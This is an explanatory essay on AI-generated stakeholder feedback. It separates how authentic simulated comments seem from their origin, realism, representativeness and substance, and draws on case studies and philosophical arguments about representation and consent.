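# Perceived authenticity and substance in AI-generated stakeholder feedback

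## What simulated stakeholder feedback is, and four things a reader may be judging

Simulated stakeholder feedback is commentary that a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes in the role of someone affected by a decision, such as a resident, customer, patient or voter. An organisation with a plan, product or policy gives the model a description of a person, called the persona, and an account of the proposal, then asks how that person would react. The real people the persona is supposed to represent are its constituency. The feedback costs little and is available early, often before anyone has run a survey or held a hearing. Readers usually can't check it against the constituency, so they have to judge it from the text.

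### From persona to comment

Personas vary in how much detail they give the model. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies, some of which told the model only that it was a person from New York City, while others supplied rows of survey data. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses both a short and a detailed version. The short one lists sex, age, education and income. For the detailed one, a model turns those four facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies and a most memorable experience, written so that "a reader feels meeting a genuine person". The model invents everything beyond the four facts, so the persona is more vivid but contains no more real information.

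Sometimes the model also invents the stakeholders. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses one prompt to request ten stakeholders on a policy topic, in pairs with opposing interests, and a second to lengthen each description a sentence at a time. Stakeholders generated this way disagree by design, regardless of how opinion divides in the real population.

Other developers ground their personas in records of real people. The interviewers in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) drafted a persona from a participant's survey answers, showed it to the participant, asked what it got wrong and corrected it on the spot. They also showed participants their own answers next to those the model had generated from the persona. A digital twin is a persona built from one person's recorded answers to predict that person's other answers.

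The content of a persona's description matters as much as its length. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) describes two otherwise comparable tenants facing the same renovation subsidy, one of whom can easily find installers and assemble the paperwork while the other cannot. A persona based only on demographic facts would be the same for both.

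In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) used nearly the whole procedure to study a planning question, how residents of Taylor County, Texas, might receive a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre. Census tables give separate totals for characteristics such as age, income and housing, but not for every combination of them, so the researchers estimated the combinations with a standard statistical method (iterative proportional fitting) and drew 1,000 personas from the result. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 background on the state and county, a profile of the project, each persona in turn and a 13-question survey. A set of personas that answers survey questions in place of human respondents is called a synthetic sample. In this one, 43.6% of the personas were positive about the data centre, 54.2% were neutral, and 97% were worried about the environment.

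The choice of model mattered a good deal. In the same county, 20% of the simulated residents saw the economic effects as positive when GPT-5 played them, compared with 91% when Alibaba's Qwen-Max did. Wu and his co-authors had planned to calibrate the answers against a small real poll but lacked the resources, and they warn that synthetic opinions may not substitute for those of the community. Still, the method is appealing because the full set of runs, covering two counties and three models, cost $36.20 in fees.

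### Who uses it

Product designers used personas, or written profiles of typical users, long before language models existed. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) distinguishes a written profile of a user called Alice from a simulated Alice whom designers can talk to. Marketing departments and publishers now use simulated people too. According to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*, The Times of London models focus groups on its audience, though its general manager prefers the term "synthetic research" to "synthetic audiences".

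In policy consultation, eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes public bodies turning to AI to anticipate how communities will respond to changes such as zoning reform. In *LiPUP-MA* (2024), simulated residents go about daily activities under a draft urban plan, then write short comments on their journeys and the places they visit.

Political campaigns use simulated voters to test messages. In *Marginal Moments*, an experiment by the polling company Ipsos during the 2024 UK general election, four in five AI personas came to prefer a candidate from a party they had not favoured before, after reading local candidates' statements. Ipsos cautioned that its personas cannot fully replicate human decision-making. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue that parties can compare draft messages this way when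 little depends on the result, but need firmer grounding in voter data as the stakes rise. They rule out simulation when a party wants to watch people form their political views together.

Training is another use. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 articles, describes training simulations with several personas, as well as chatbots that play children with disabilities for people designing accessible technology.

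### The shopkeeper's comment

Suppose a town plans to close its main shopping street to cars. Before the public consultation opens, a council officer asks a model to respond as a 58-year-old woman who has run a hardware shop on the street for twenty years. Within seconds, the model produces a comment in which she says she has nothing against a nicer street, but half her trade is paint and cement, and nobody is going to lug that to a car park on the ring road. She adds that the delivery van can't use the alley behind the shop because it's too narrow.

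The officer has met shopkeepers like this and finds the comment convincing. Perceived authenticity is this impression that feedback came, or could have come, from a real person of the stated kind. A reader may use this one impression in place of answers to four separate questions.

| | The question about the comment | How the officer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did a person or a machine write it? | Trace how the text came about |
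| Realism | Might a hardware-shop owner write something like this? | Compare it with comments by real shopkeepers |
| Representation | Do the street's shopkeepers hold such views, and in what proportions? | Survey the shopkeepers |
| Substance | Are the points true, relevant and useful for the decision? | Measure the alley, look at sales and deliveries |

Unlike the others, representation strictly applies only to a set of comments, because it depends on whether they match the spread of opinion on the street. If seven in ten shopkeepers fear the closure and three welcome it, ten worried comments misrepresent the street even though each one is typical.

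The answers to the four questions can differ for the same text. If the alley really is too narrow for the van, the council has a delivery problem, whether a shopkeeper or a machine pointed it out. If the model made the alley up, the point is worthless however well it reads. (The *LiPUP-MA* prompt tells the simulated residents not to invent urban facts.) If a real bicycle shop owner writes in to support removing the cars, the comment's origin and realism are beyond doubt, but the owner may be the only trader on the street who expects to gain. The simulated hardware seller could be lifelike in every detail while most of her neighbours run cafés and would like to put tables on the road, and a reader couldn't tell that from her comment.

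A text can also have a mixed origin, with AI supplying the words for a view that a real person holds. The RTPI, the professional body for town planners in the UK, describes residents using AI to write objections to planning applications, and acknowledges that this may give some of them the confidence to take part for the first time. Readers' impressions of authenticity don't establish who wrote a text. 404 Media reported on a study in which 948 people in the UK rated AI impersonations of public figures as more authentic than the figures' real answers in a televised debate.

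*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that sound like a constituency also make its arguments. US federal agencies must publish proposed rules and invite public comment. The researchers had several models comment on 558 of these proposals, both without a persona and as seven types of stakeholder, including labour unions, industry and private individuals. They then compared the results with comments filed by real people and organisations. Between 65% and 82% of the argumentative frames and style features in the models' comments also appeared in real comments on the same proposal, compared with 18% to 30% of the claims. Adding personas changed the share of matching claims by about two percentage points at most.

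Some of that gap may come from the measure itself, because a broad style feature such as "cites current market trends" is easier to match than a specific claim about a specific provision. The comparison also covers only those who chose to comment, who may differ from the wider group. But the result fits the hardware seller well, since the voice is right and most of the points do not appear in the real record. Spangher and colleagues did not try to assess whether those extra points were any good, which is a question of substance.

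### Visible signs and hidden facts

The officer can see the comment but not the facts behind it. Psychologists have a standard way of describing this position, the lens model, which *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces to Egon Brunswik and, before him, to his colleague Fritz Heider. In this model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. The cues are the lens through which the person sees the hidden fact.

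The lens has two kinds of link. The first connects the hidden fact to each cue. Its strength is called the cue's validity, meaning how well the cue tracks the fact. (Brunswik called this "ecological validity", a phrase that many researchers now use for how closely an experiment resembles real life.) The second connects each cue to the judgement, and its strength is the weight the reader gives the cue. A judgement can go wrong because a cue has little to do with the fact, or because the reader overlooks a good cue or interprets it backwards.

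Kenneth Hammond's 1955 study shows how researchers test this. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also correlated each feature with the test scores and with the clinicians' estimates, so he could examine the two links separately.

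Later researchers put the relationship into an equation, which Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, give as:

r = G × Re × Ri + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Ri²))

Here r is accuracy, the correlation between judgement and fact. Re is how well the cues, taken together, predict the fact. Ri is how consistently the person applies their own way of weighing the cues, and G is how closely that weighing matches the best one. C covers any agreement between judgement and fact that a simple weighted sum of cues misses. If C is zero, the second term drops out and accuracy is G × Re × Ri. Suppose the cues in a set of comments predict a hidden fact with a correlation of only 0.3. Then even a perfectly consistent reader with perfect weights has an accuracy of 0.3, and reading the same cues more carefully cannot raise it.

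For the officer, this means that a cue is valid only for a particular question. The chatty tone of the hardware seller's comment may be decent evidence of realism, if shopkeepers do write like that. It is very poor evidence of how many shopkeepers agree with her, and no evidence of the width of the alley. Even its link to realism can be manipulated, since anyone can ask for a chatty tone in the prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model to judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and cites earlier research in which readers took first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author. Those signs are plausible but invalid, and a persona prompt routinely produces both.

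People can learn which cues to trust, but they need to find out when they were wrong. Scholten and colleagues give the example of a tourist who guesses the heights of skyscrapers in Manhattan and hears the true height from a guide after every guess. With enough repetition, the tourist comes to rely on the better cues. Before that, people tend to go by whatever stands out most. Unless somebody surveys the street, the officer gets no such correction and can read hundreds of simulated comments without learning how far they were from the shopkeepers' real opinions.

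### Looking right and testing right

A persona has face validity if it looks credible. Testing it against data is a separate step, in which researchers compare its attributes or answers with those of the people it represents. In the review by Amin and colleagues, 37 of 81 articles (about 45%) set out no clear method of evaluation. Of the 44 that did, 25 used human judges and only nine compared the personas with a benchmark such as real-world data or an established standard. People often use the Persona Perception Scale to rate how credible, complete, consistent and clear they find a persona, and whether they would be willing to use it, so a good score mostly measures perceived authenticity.

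Two studies in the review illustrate the difference. In one, 148 people rated AI-made personas above personas made without a language model for credibility, clarity and several other qualities. In the other, 72% of AI-made personas of technology professionals had attended elite universities, compared with about 9% of real professionals in LinkedIn data. These were different personas, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw one of those profiles would find nothing odd about an engineer with a degree from a famous university, so the error appears only when someone counts across many profiles. Checks against data can also favour the personas. A third study reported 89% accuracy in simulating consumers' preferences, measured against a real survey.

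Twelve of the 44 articles used a language model as a judge. Four of those had it assess surface credibility, and only two or three involved statistical tests. In some articles the same model both wrote and evaluated the personas. Amin and colleagues regard this as a particular risk because a model may rate its own habits favorably. If it writes every shopkeeper as gruff and hostile to change, it may also rate gruff, hostile shopkeepers as credible. The review calls the worst outcome "Potemkin personas", Muller and Seaborn's term for personas staged to look good.

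These figures describe research practice up to August 2025. They cover personas for design work in general, and only 17 of the 81 articles presented them as chatbots. An article without an evaluation may still contain accurate personas, but it gives readers no grounds for thinking so. Batzner and colleagues found a similar gap in AI research itself, where only 35% of the 63 studies they reviewed discussed whether the personas were representative. In 43%, the target was an undifferentiated "general population", so there was no specific group whose views could be compared with the personas' answers.

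## Why readers trust feedback that sounds real and behaves as expected

Judging feedback by how it sounds can be reasonable. When a council first sketches a plan to close a street, nobody knows what the shopkeepers think of it, and the shopkeepers may not have formed an opinion yet. A survey costs money and takes weeks. Even the Taylor County simulation had to do without a real poll. In some fields, no amount of money would make a real-world test possible. For example, nobody can stage a bomb scare in a full stadium to see whether the crowd behaves like the simulated one.

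Experience with a group is also evidence about it. An officer who has dealt with a street's traders for ten years knows when deliveries come and what people complained about last time. If a simulated shopkeeper worries about losing parking on a day when the weekly market closes the road anyway, the officer will notice the mistake, which an outsider would probably miss.

How well this protects the officer depends on how many errors go unnoticed. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 simulated comments are misleading. An expert who discards 30 of those, along with five sound ones, keeps 65 comments, of which 20 (31%) are misleading. A newcomer who discards only eight misleading comments, along with five sound ones, keeps 87, of which 42 (48%) are misleading, which is hardly better than the 50% they would have by accepting every comment. More generally, the fact that a comment sounds right to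 someone counts in its favour only to the extent that they would have noticed if it were wrong.

### Predictability as an early basis of trust

Psychologists have long connected trust with being able to predict what someone will do. *Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divided trust between partners into predictability, dependability and faith, and linked these to successive stages of a relationship. Predictability concerns particular actions. For example, a partner who has always phoned when running late will probably phone tonight. Dependability is a belief about what kind of person the partner is, and faith is a feeling of security about a future the couple can't foresee. Predictability is the least demanding of the three because it requires only a record of past behaviour.

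The evidence for this sequence is thin. The survey covered established couples, so it couldn't show how trust begins. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and notes that there is still little research on how trust develops. A later study that followed couples for two years suggests that trust depends on more than behaviour. Trust rose or fell mainly with whether people credited their partner with good motives, even after the partner had behaved badly. A persona has no motives, so its reader has little besides its behaviour to judge it by.

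Rempel also points out that people can be as sure of a bad outcome as of a good one. You can say that you trust an enemy to harm you, although Rempel would call this distrust. Similarly, the officer may fully expect a simulated hardware seller to oppose the street closure, and may feel more confident in the simulation when she does.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied ideas about trust between people to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust replaces supervision when people can't observe something directly, and it guides them when a machine is too complex to understand fully. Both conditions apply to a council officer reading a page of simulated comments. But Lee and See had in mind machines such as autopilots, whose mistakes tend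 to become apparent. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, whereas an officer who trusts a misleading comment may never learn that it was misleading.

Lee and See also define terms for describing misplaced trust. Calibration is how closely trust matches a system's capabilities, and overtrust is trust that exceeds them. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A reader who finds every fluent persona about equally convincing has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is right. Specificity means trusting a particular function, such as imitating how shopkeepers talk, rather than everything the model does.

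Communication researchers have described two shortcuts that people use to judge information they can't easily check. One is consistency, where people believe a claim more readily when other sources agree with it. The other is based on violated expectations, where people tend to doubt information that clashes with what they expected and often reject it without looking further. These shortcuts save effort but can mislead readers of simulated feedback. Ten personas who agree may look like ten sources, although a single model wrote all their answers. Readers also have no reason to check a comment that meets all their expectations.

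Some of those expectations come from the reader's own personality. Lee and See describe research in which people preferred software whose manner resembled their own. Dominant users liked phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users liked more tentative wording. A reader can therefore warm to a simulated resident because its manner resembles their own, whether or not it resembles that of real residents.

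### A university team and a simulated stadium

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how a university's emergency preparedness team came to rely on simulated people. The researchers worked with the team from May 2024 to August 2025 and knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had made such a simulation part of their practice. Their main partners were three directors, responsible for disaster recovery, reputation and social media, and two preparedness specialists. The team normally started from the previous year's plans and discussed improvements. One specialist said that in tabletop exercises they were dealing with "a kind of blank human" and everyone behaved the same way. The team did not promise to use what the researchers produced.

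In the first version, 100 simulated students received a lockdown announcement and passed messages about it through a small online network. The team cared about misinformation but saw no way to tell whether these rumours resembled real ones, because much of the real talk happens in private channels or among people overseas. The team found a simulation useful only if they could check its output against experience, observation or records, a requirement Li and colleagues call the "validation filter". Plausible messages alone did not persuade these readers, even though they were experts with good reason to want the tool.

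The two sides settled instead on the graduation ceremony, which happens every year and which anyone present can watch. In early April 2025 the researchers showed the team a simulation with 500 students in a simplified stadium. The team listed what it lacked, including aisles and bottlenecks, volunteer coordinators, provision for disabled people and a realistic announcement. By late April the researchers had a version with 3,000 agents that included all of these, and three team members were much more confident in it. The disaster recovery director noticed that crowds jammed well before the exits, as students heading for distant gates ran into one another. The team used recordings of the simulation to train coordinators for that year's ceremony.

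The team's confidence had grown, and training had begun, before anyone compared the simulation with a real ceremony. When the researchers watched the one in May, more than half of those attending were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats as graduates went to find their relatives. The April version of the simulation left families and friends out and had only students and coordinators. Li and colleagues describe the families' role as unanticipated, though they also report that one of the specialists pointed out the gap after seeing a students-only version.

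The next version had nearly 13,000 agents, including families. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose where each agent wanted to go and wrote its messages, while fixed rules moved it through the crowd. In June the team watched a simulated exit with no emergency. The disaster recovery director said it "mirrored the 20 minutes" that the real one takes, and that this gave them "some baseline trust". Once the team had accepted the simulation of a routine exit, they were willing to use it for emergencies they had never seen, which Li and colleagues call the "trust bootstrap". This resembles the step from predictability to faith in the 1985 account of couples.

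The 20-minute match supports that step less than it seems to. The researchers had revised the model after watching the May ceremony, so its result was not an independent prediction. A good floor plan and sensible walking rules might produce a 20-minute exit even if the language model were wrong about what people say and decide when frightened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed the crowd under threat, when fear and the presence of authority could change how people coordinate.

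A familiar result had first led the team to trust the simulation, and that trust made them willing to consider unfamiliar results, including ones that went against their own ideas. In August 2025 the researchers simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long it took for 80% of the agents to leave. The team had first thought of moving the coordinators, but this made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in the severe-weather scenario. One specialist suggested a gate behind the stage, but it was less efficient than the northwest exit, so the team dropped the idea.

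The team decided to train coordinators to guide both nearby and distant groups when a threat was confined to one place, and to use different evacuation procedures for different kinds of emergency. The northwest exit had the clearest numerical evidence in its favor, but it went to a formal feasibility review because it required altering the stadium. The team found the simulation most useful for decisions within its own authority, which is limited in a bomb threat, for instance, because the police take command. In its report that August, the team committed to using the simulation for further planning and training.

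The simulation was useful largely because of what it got wrong. Li and colleagues call the team's corrections "fix-it" responses. One specialist saw every agent walking at the same speed and asked about disabled people who would need an exit with a ramp. Another remarked that families were missing, and a colleague added that relatives who don't know the campus would arrange to meet at a landmark such as the goal post. The disaster recovery director noticed that the simulation left out the bleachers and the several thousand people in them. Such details had rarely come up in interviews. These corrections are good evidence that experienced readers can spot errors, at least visible ones in a stadium they know well. Li and colleagues suggest asking such readers "what's missing here?" instead of whether the output is correct.

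Li and colleagues also warn that the agents behaved fluently and plausibly even when the researchers had specified little about their surroundings. They came to see this plausibility as "a liability rather than an asset", because it made the output look relevant to policy without showing where its relevance ended. They add that growing trust may lead people to overlook errors and demographic bias. The researchers studied one team that worked closely with them, and they did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

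### Smaller studies of realism and trust

In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) studied 12 non-autistic people from a university setting. Each chatted with an AI character whose direct, literal style is common among autistic people, and received feedback on how their messages might be misread. Five participants were sceptical at first because the system used AI, but came to trust it. They found the conversation realistic and the explanations relatable and logical, and one called the character "almost creepily realistic". Another, who had grown up with an autistic father, was the only participant reported to trust the feedback partly because it matched their own reasoning.

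Knowing little about autism could also encourage trust. One participant with no prior knowledge was open to the feedback because they didn't feel qualified to question it. But experience didn't always help people recognise an error. Two participants, including the one with the autistic father, thought the character underestimated autistic people by treating simple emojis as confusing. Three autistic students who advised the project had explained that things which look simple can be confusing in some contexts, so the two participants may have been wrong to find the character unrealistic.

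NeuroBridge relied mainly on participants' self-reports and did not measure whether those who trusted the system most had the best grounds for doing so. Most participants found the system's portrayal of autism accurate, which Haroon and colleagues take to suggest that users may also readily accept an AI's misrepresentations of disability.

In *UXAgent* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five researchers who test websites for a living examined records of 60 AI agents, each with its own persona, that had tried to buy a jacket from a test shop. One researcher said the agents were appealing because even five or ten people for a pilot study are hard to find. Lu and colleagues report that the researchers gained trust in the data by watching recordings of the agents using the browser. On average, the researchers rated the data 3.6 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 3.0 for realism. Some objected that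 the agents' recorded thoughts were far too detailed for a real shopper.

A longer version, also called *UXAgent* (2025), gives the individual ratings but does not repeat the finding about recordings. Four of the five researchers rated trustworthiness at 4 or 5, and the other gave it 1. The researchers who trusted the data most and least also found it the most and least realistic, respectively, but with five people this is only a hint. Even if watching the replays made the agents more believable, the researchers rated replays lowest for helpfulness, at 2.8, compared with 4.8 for interviewing an agent.

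People can also read too much into believable data. One researcher compared the shopping habits of agents called Jake, although the system had assigned the names at random. The same researcher noticed that non-binary agents bought less and guessed that the shop had too few unisex jackets. One agent's log fitted the guess, and the longer paper presents this as proof. Neither version compares the agents with human shoppers, so nobody knows whether real customers would have had the same trouble. The study recorded the five researchers' impressions and how they worked with the data, but it did not check the data itself.

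*Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions* (Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated patients built for training doctors. The "accuser" was angry and confrontational, and the "rationalizer" was detached and gave long explanations. Early versions refused therapy so stubbornly that even expert testers couldn't persuade them, so the developers wrote conditions under which the patients would give in. They also tried adding gestures, but removed them because the patients sighed repeatedly or slammed doors in the consulting room. Much of the patients' realism came from this kind of tuning.

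Attendees at an international congress on psychosomatic medicine then chatted with one patient each. After exclusions, 14 people gave the accuser an average authenticity rating of 3.8 out of 5, and 15 gave the rationalizer 3.7. Yet the adjectives participants picked for the rationalizer described an accuser as often as a rationalizer (41.5% each). A patient can evidently seem authentic without coming across quite as its designers meant. Bodonhelyi and colleagues also used software to score the emotional tone of text, but they did not compare the patients with real ones or test whether trainees improved. The participants' ratings measure how authentic the patients seemed, so any effect on trust is an inference.

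### Where relying on authenticity makes most sense

Training is one of the better uses of AI-generated feedback. A student doctor who practises on an angry patient needs a patient who could exist, and it matters much less how common such patients are. Professionals who have met hundreds of patients can judge this well, so their ratings are some evidence that a simulated patient is realistic. Training can still pass on mistakes. One NeuroBridge participant concluded that the literal-minded character had slightly below-average reading comprehension, which Haroon and colleagues count as a reinforced stereotype. In another example, the first recordings shown to the stadium coordinators left out the families.

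Li and colleagues expect such simulations to work best for planning when a normal situation recurs and can be observed, planners can change something themselves, and results come in practical terms such as minutes or staff numbers. They suggest using them to manage passengers during regular transit disruptions or to allocate hospital beds when demand follows a known cycle. They are much less hopeful about long-term climate adaptation and online misinformation, which often lack a stable baseline to observe. Expert readers help in all these settings if their expertise comes from seeing what the group does and having regular chances to find out when they were wrong.

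Many public consultations fall somewhere in between, because they concern a change that the place has never been through. The officer with the street closure could borrow the team's method and start with something the traders have experienced, such as last year's roadworks. The officer would ask the model how the traders reacted and compare its answers with the letters the council received. A good match would be a better reason for trust than a convincing tone, though whether predictable answers are generally more accurate is a separate question. The match would also support trust in the model's answers about the closure only to the extent that the two cases are alike, and one difference is that the traders knew traffic would return after the six weeks of roadworks.

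## The view that only the affected group can supply its own feedback

On one view, feedback is authentic only if it comes from the people affected and they have standing, a recognised right to speak on the matter for themselves or for others. Making a simulation more realistic meets neither condition, just as a flawless forged signature doesn't commit the person named. On this view, even if simulated traders, tested on last year's roadworks, made exactly the complaints in the real traders' letters, the council would still have no feedback from the traders about the closure.

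In *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, the philosophers Townsend and Lupin (2021) distinguish speaking as a member of a group, which means voicing its typical outlook, from speaking for the group, which commits it to what is said. When a drug company's spokesperson announces a trial result, for example, the company has to answer for the claim. A speaker can commit a group in this way only if the group has authorised her, she means to speak for it, and the audience recognises her as its spokesperson. The simulated hardware seller speaks as a shopkeeper at most. No trader appointed her, so an officer who reports that "the shopkeepers object" has made her a spokesperson without asking the shopkeepers.

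Another philosopher, Wendy Salkin, argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative just by treating them as one. Townsend and Lupin reply that this would let an authority get a community's agreement by dealing only with members willing to agree. Personas would make this easier still, since the officer could keep rewriting the prompt until the shopkeeper persona agreed.

### What a persona lacks

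A persona has no stake in the decision. A real hardware seller could lose her business if the plan removes the cars, which gives her a claim to be heard and a reason to think hard about it. Even human volunteers may answer differently when they have nothing at risk. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), paid online workers considered a plan for a fictional city, and the treatment group focused less on personal inconvenience. The paper advises caution about that result because the plan didn't affect any participant's own commute or property value.

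A persona also cannot consent on anyone's behalf. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before treating him. The tests may spare him harm, but the clinic could end up relying on a prediction that he would accept a treatment instead of asking him. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, extend the point to communities. They want the people a simulation portrays to help choose its scenarios and assumptions before anyone builds it, and to have a formal chance to contest the results.

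A third argument is that people represented by an AI proxy lose a chance to change their minds. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, assume for the sake of argument that an AI representative works well, and ask what democracy would still lose. A proxy built from an initial survey freezes people's preferences, though its designers could fix this by consulting them again. The more serious loss is that people no longer meet opponents, see the matter from the other side and adjust their views. Lazar and Manuali value that exchange both for its own sake and because it helps people live with decisions that go against them. Personas do shift position in simulated debates, but Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found similar shifts when the personas couldn't see one another's contributions.

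People can also object to how others portray them. If the council's simulated shopkeepers all sound gruff and hostile to change, a real shopkeeper who reads the comments can call them a caricature. The persona has no view of its own portrayal, and real shopkeepers can complain only if the council shows them the comments.

Finally, a persona can't hold anyone to account. A trader who spoke at a hearing can return a year later to ask what the council did about deliveries, and she can vote against the councillors or go to the local paper. Luo and colleagues add that a simulation makes it harder for real people to do this, because the developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others. US discrimination law, for example, requires a decision traceable to an identifiable actor. Luo and colleagues propose an official record of who commissioned the simulation, chose the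 scenarios and validated the model, and they want someone other than the commissioning body to do the validation. Such rules would restore some accountability, but only if real people can use them.

### Nineteen researchers interview a model

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 US-based researchers who conduct interviews to try interviewing a simulated participant. Sixteen worked in universities, and their subjects included gig work, assistive technology and remote learning. Each brought an anonymised transcript from a recent study, wrote a persona resembling the people in it and interviewed OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo for 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers could then compare the model's answers with what real people had told them, although they judged the match by eye.

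Most of the researchers were sceptical at first and were surprised by how closely the model's answers resembled those of real participants. One, called Henri in the study, found that its answers about having little say over care home routines closely matched what older residents had told him. Nadia, who studied identity on social media, found no glaring factual errors. She also wondered whether recruiting online had narrowed her own sample, much as relying on online text narrows a model's training data.

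Cameron was impressed enough to consider using the method, until she compared two personas. One was a low-income Latina from Texas, the first in her family to go to college, who had just been admitted to an Ivy League university. The other was described only as a student admitted to an Ivy League university. The model gave the second student early preparation, ample resources and a supportive family, while its answers for the first focused on what her community lacked. Many of Cameron's real participants had been challenging these same assumptions about merit. She might well have accepted either interview if she had read it without the other.

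The researchers' main complaint was that the simulated feedback lacked concrete incidents. A ride-share driver had told Daria about a car that broke down on a Saturday evening, whereas the model produced tidy lists of concerns. The model also blended different people's viewpoints. Elliot, who studied workers' views of AI, noticed that his simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Daria called the model's output a "simulacrum of stories that people shared".

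Real participants also resisted the interviewer, or took time to open up. Daria had assumed that the apps gave drivers little information, but some drivers told her they got all they needed. The model's answers tended to follow the premise of the question. Occupational therapists first gave Henri the textbook answer that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but admitted on the fourth day that they often have to. One gig worker clearly knew more about a sensitive practice than he wanted to tell Sophia, a reluctance that an interviewer can respect and that a model doesn't have.

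Kapania and colleagues also describe how a researcher who writes the persona, picks its traits and can rerun the prompt may steer the answers towards what they expect, perhaps without noticing. The participants worried about consent too, because the model's training data includes things people wrote online without agreeing to have them used in research. A simulated gig worker might reveal tactics for resisting an employer that real workers had shared only among themselves.

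Kapania and colleagues connect these worries through the surrogate effect, an idea from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity*. Atanasoski and Vora argue that people present robots and AI as stand-ins that free humans from degrading work, while hiding the low-paid human labour that keeps the machines running. According to Kapania and colleagues, stand-ins in research displace the people they represent, because an approximation replaces those people's own account. For example, people can easily overlook that no shopkeeper was consulted once the council's file has a page headed "shopkeeper feedback".

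In the interviews, experienced readers found specific faults in the output of one 2024 model given a simple prompt, and newer models may well produce more vivid stories. The interviews don't show that simulations displace real participants, since none of the 19 interviewees had replaced participants with a model. Testing for that would require checking whether organisations that buy simulations go on to consult fewer people. The interviewees also had a professional interest in the outcome, and several feared that simulated interviews would further devalue a method that other academics already regard as less rigorous.

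### The values that participation serves

An earlier paper makes the case from principle. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants in research, product design or AI development, three of them commercial products. Fourteen cited speed, eight cited lower costs, eight cited more diverse data and six cited protecting people from harm. (William Agnew also co-wrote *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

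Agnew and colleagues list four practical obstacles: models generate false information, the attitudes they express date from their training, they represent minority opinions poorly, and text can't capture data such as reaction times. They accept that technical progress may remove all four. But they argue that replacing people with models also conflicts with three values, and that no improvement in the models can resolve this conflict.

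They use representation, the first value, to mean acting in people's interests and responding when those interests change, rather than statistically matching a group's opinions. The proposals gave people no way to correct a model that misrepresented them. The second value is inclusion, which they trace to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay demanding that citizen participation redistribute power. Participants can withhold data, opt out, complain, resist, or report an unethical project to a regulator or the press. When a model replaces them, these powers pass to the developers or disappear.

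The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret a participant's behaviour partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues picture an alien that wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse and records a two on a seven-point scale comparing two websites. The researcher has a data point but no reason to think it expresses a preference. Models learn from human writing, so they are less foreign than the alien, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can imagine themselves in a model's place.

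Inclusion is the most persuasive of the three in a public consultation, where participants are supposed to have some influence. It matters less in an ordinary product survey, where respondents tick boxes and never learn what happened to their answers. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much human participation is shallow in this way. They also allow for substitutes that participants help plan and supervise, and for communities that, when asked, would rather not take part.

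### Absent groups, poor spokespeople and rehearsals

Accepting feedback only from the affected people themselves can leave some of them unheard. Cleaners who work nights rarely attend an evening hearing, and a simulated cleaner might at least lead the council to think about buses at five in the morning. A student assembly has tried something similar by simulating people who were absent. Some of Kapania's interviewees saw a case for simulating people whom researchers can't safely approach, such as hate groups, or for using simulation to spare people from reliving discrimination, but the interviewees disagreed about both uses.

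Agnew and colleagues find it ironic to respond to people's exclusion by simulating them, which they think devalues those people's experience further. Luo and colleagues raise the more practical concern that once a simulated result enters the policy record, later decision-makers may treat it as an established baseline, even if everyone first regarded it as provisional. A simulated cleaner is therefore easiest to defend when nobody would otherwise have thought of cleaners and her comment prompts the council to find real ones. She is harder to defend if the council could have heard from real cleaners by holding a second meeting at another hour.

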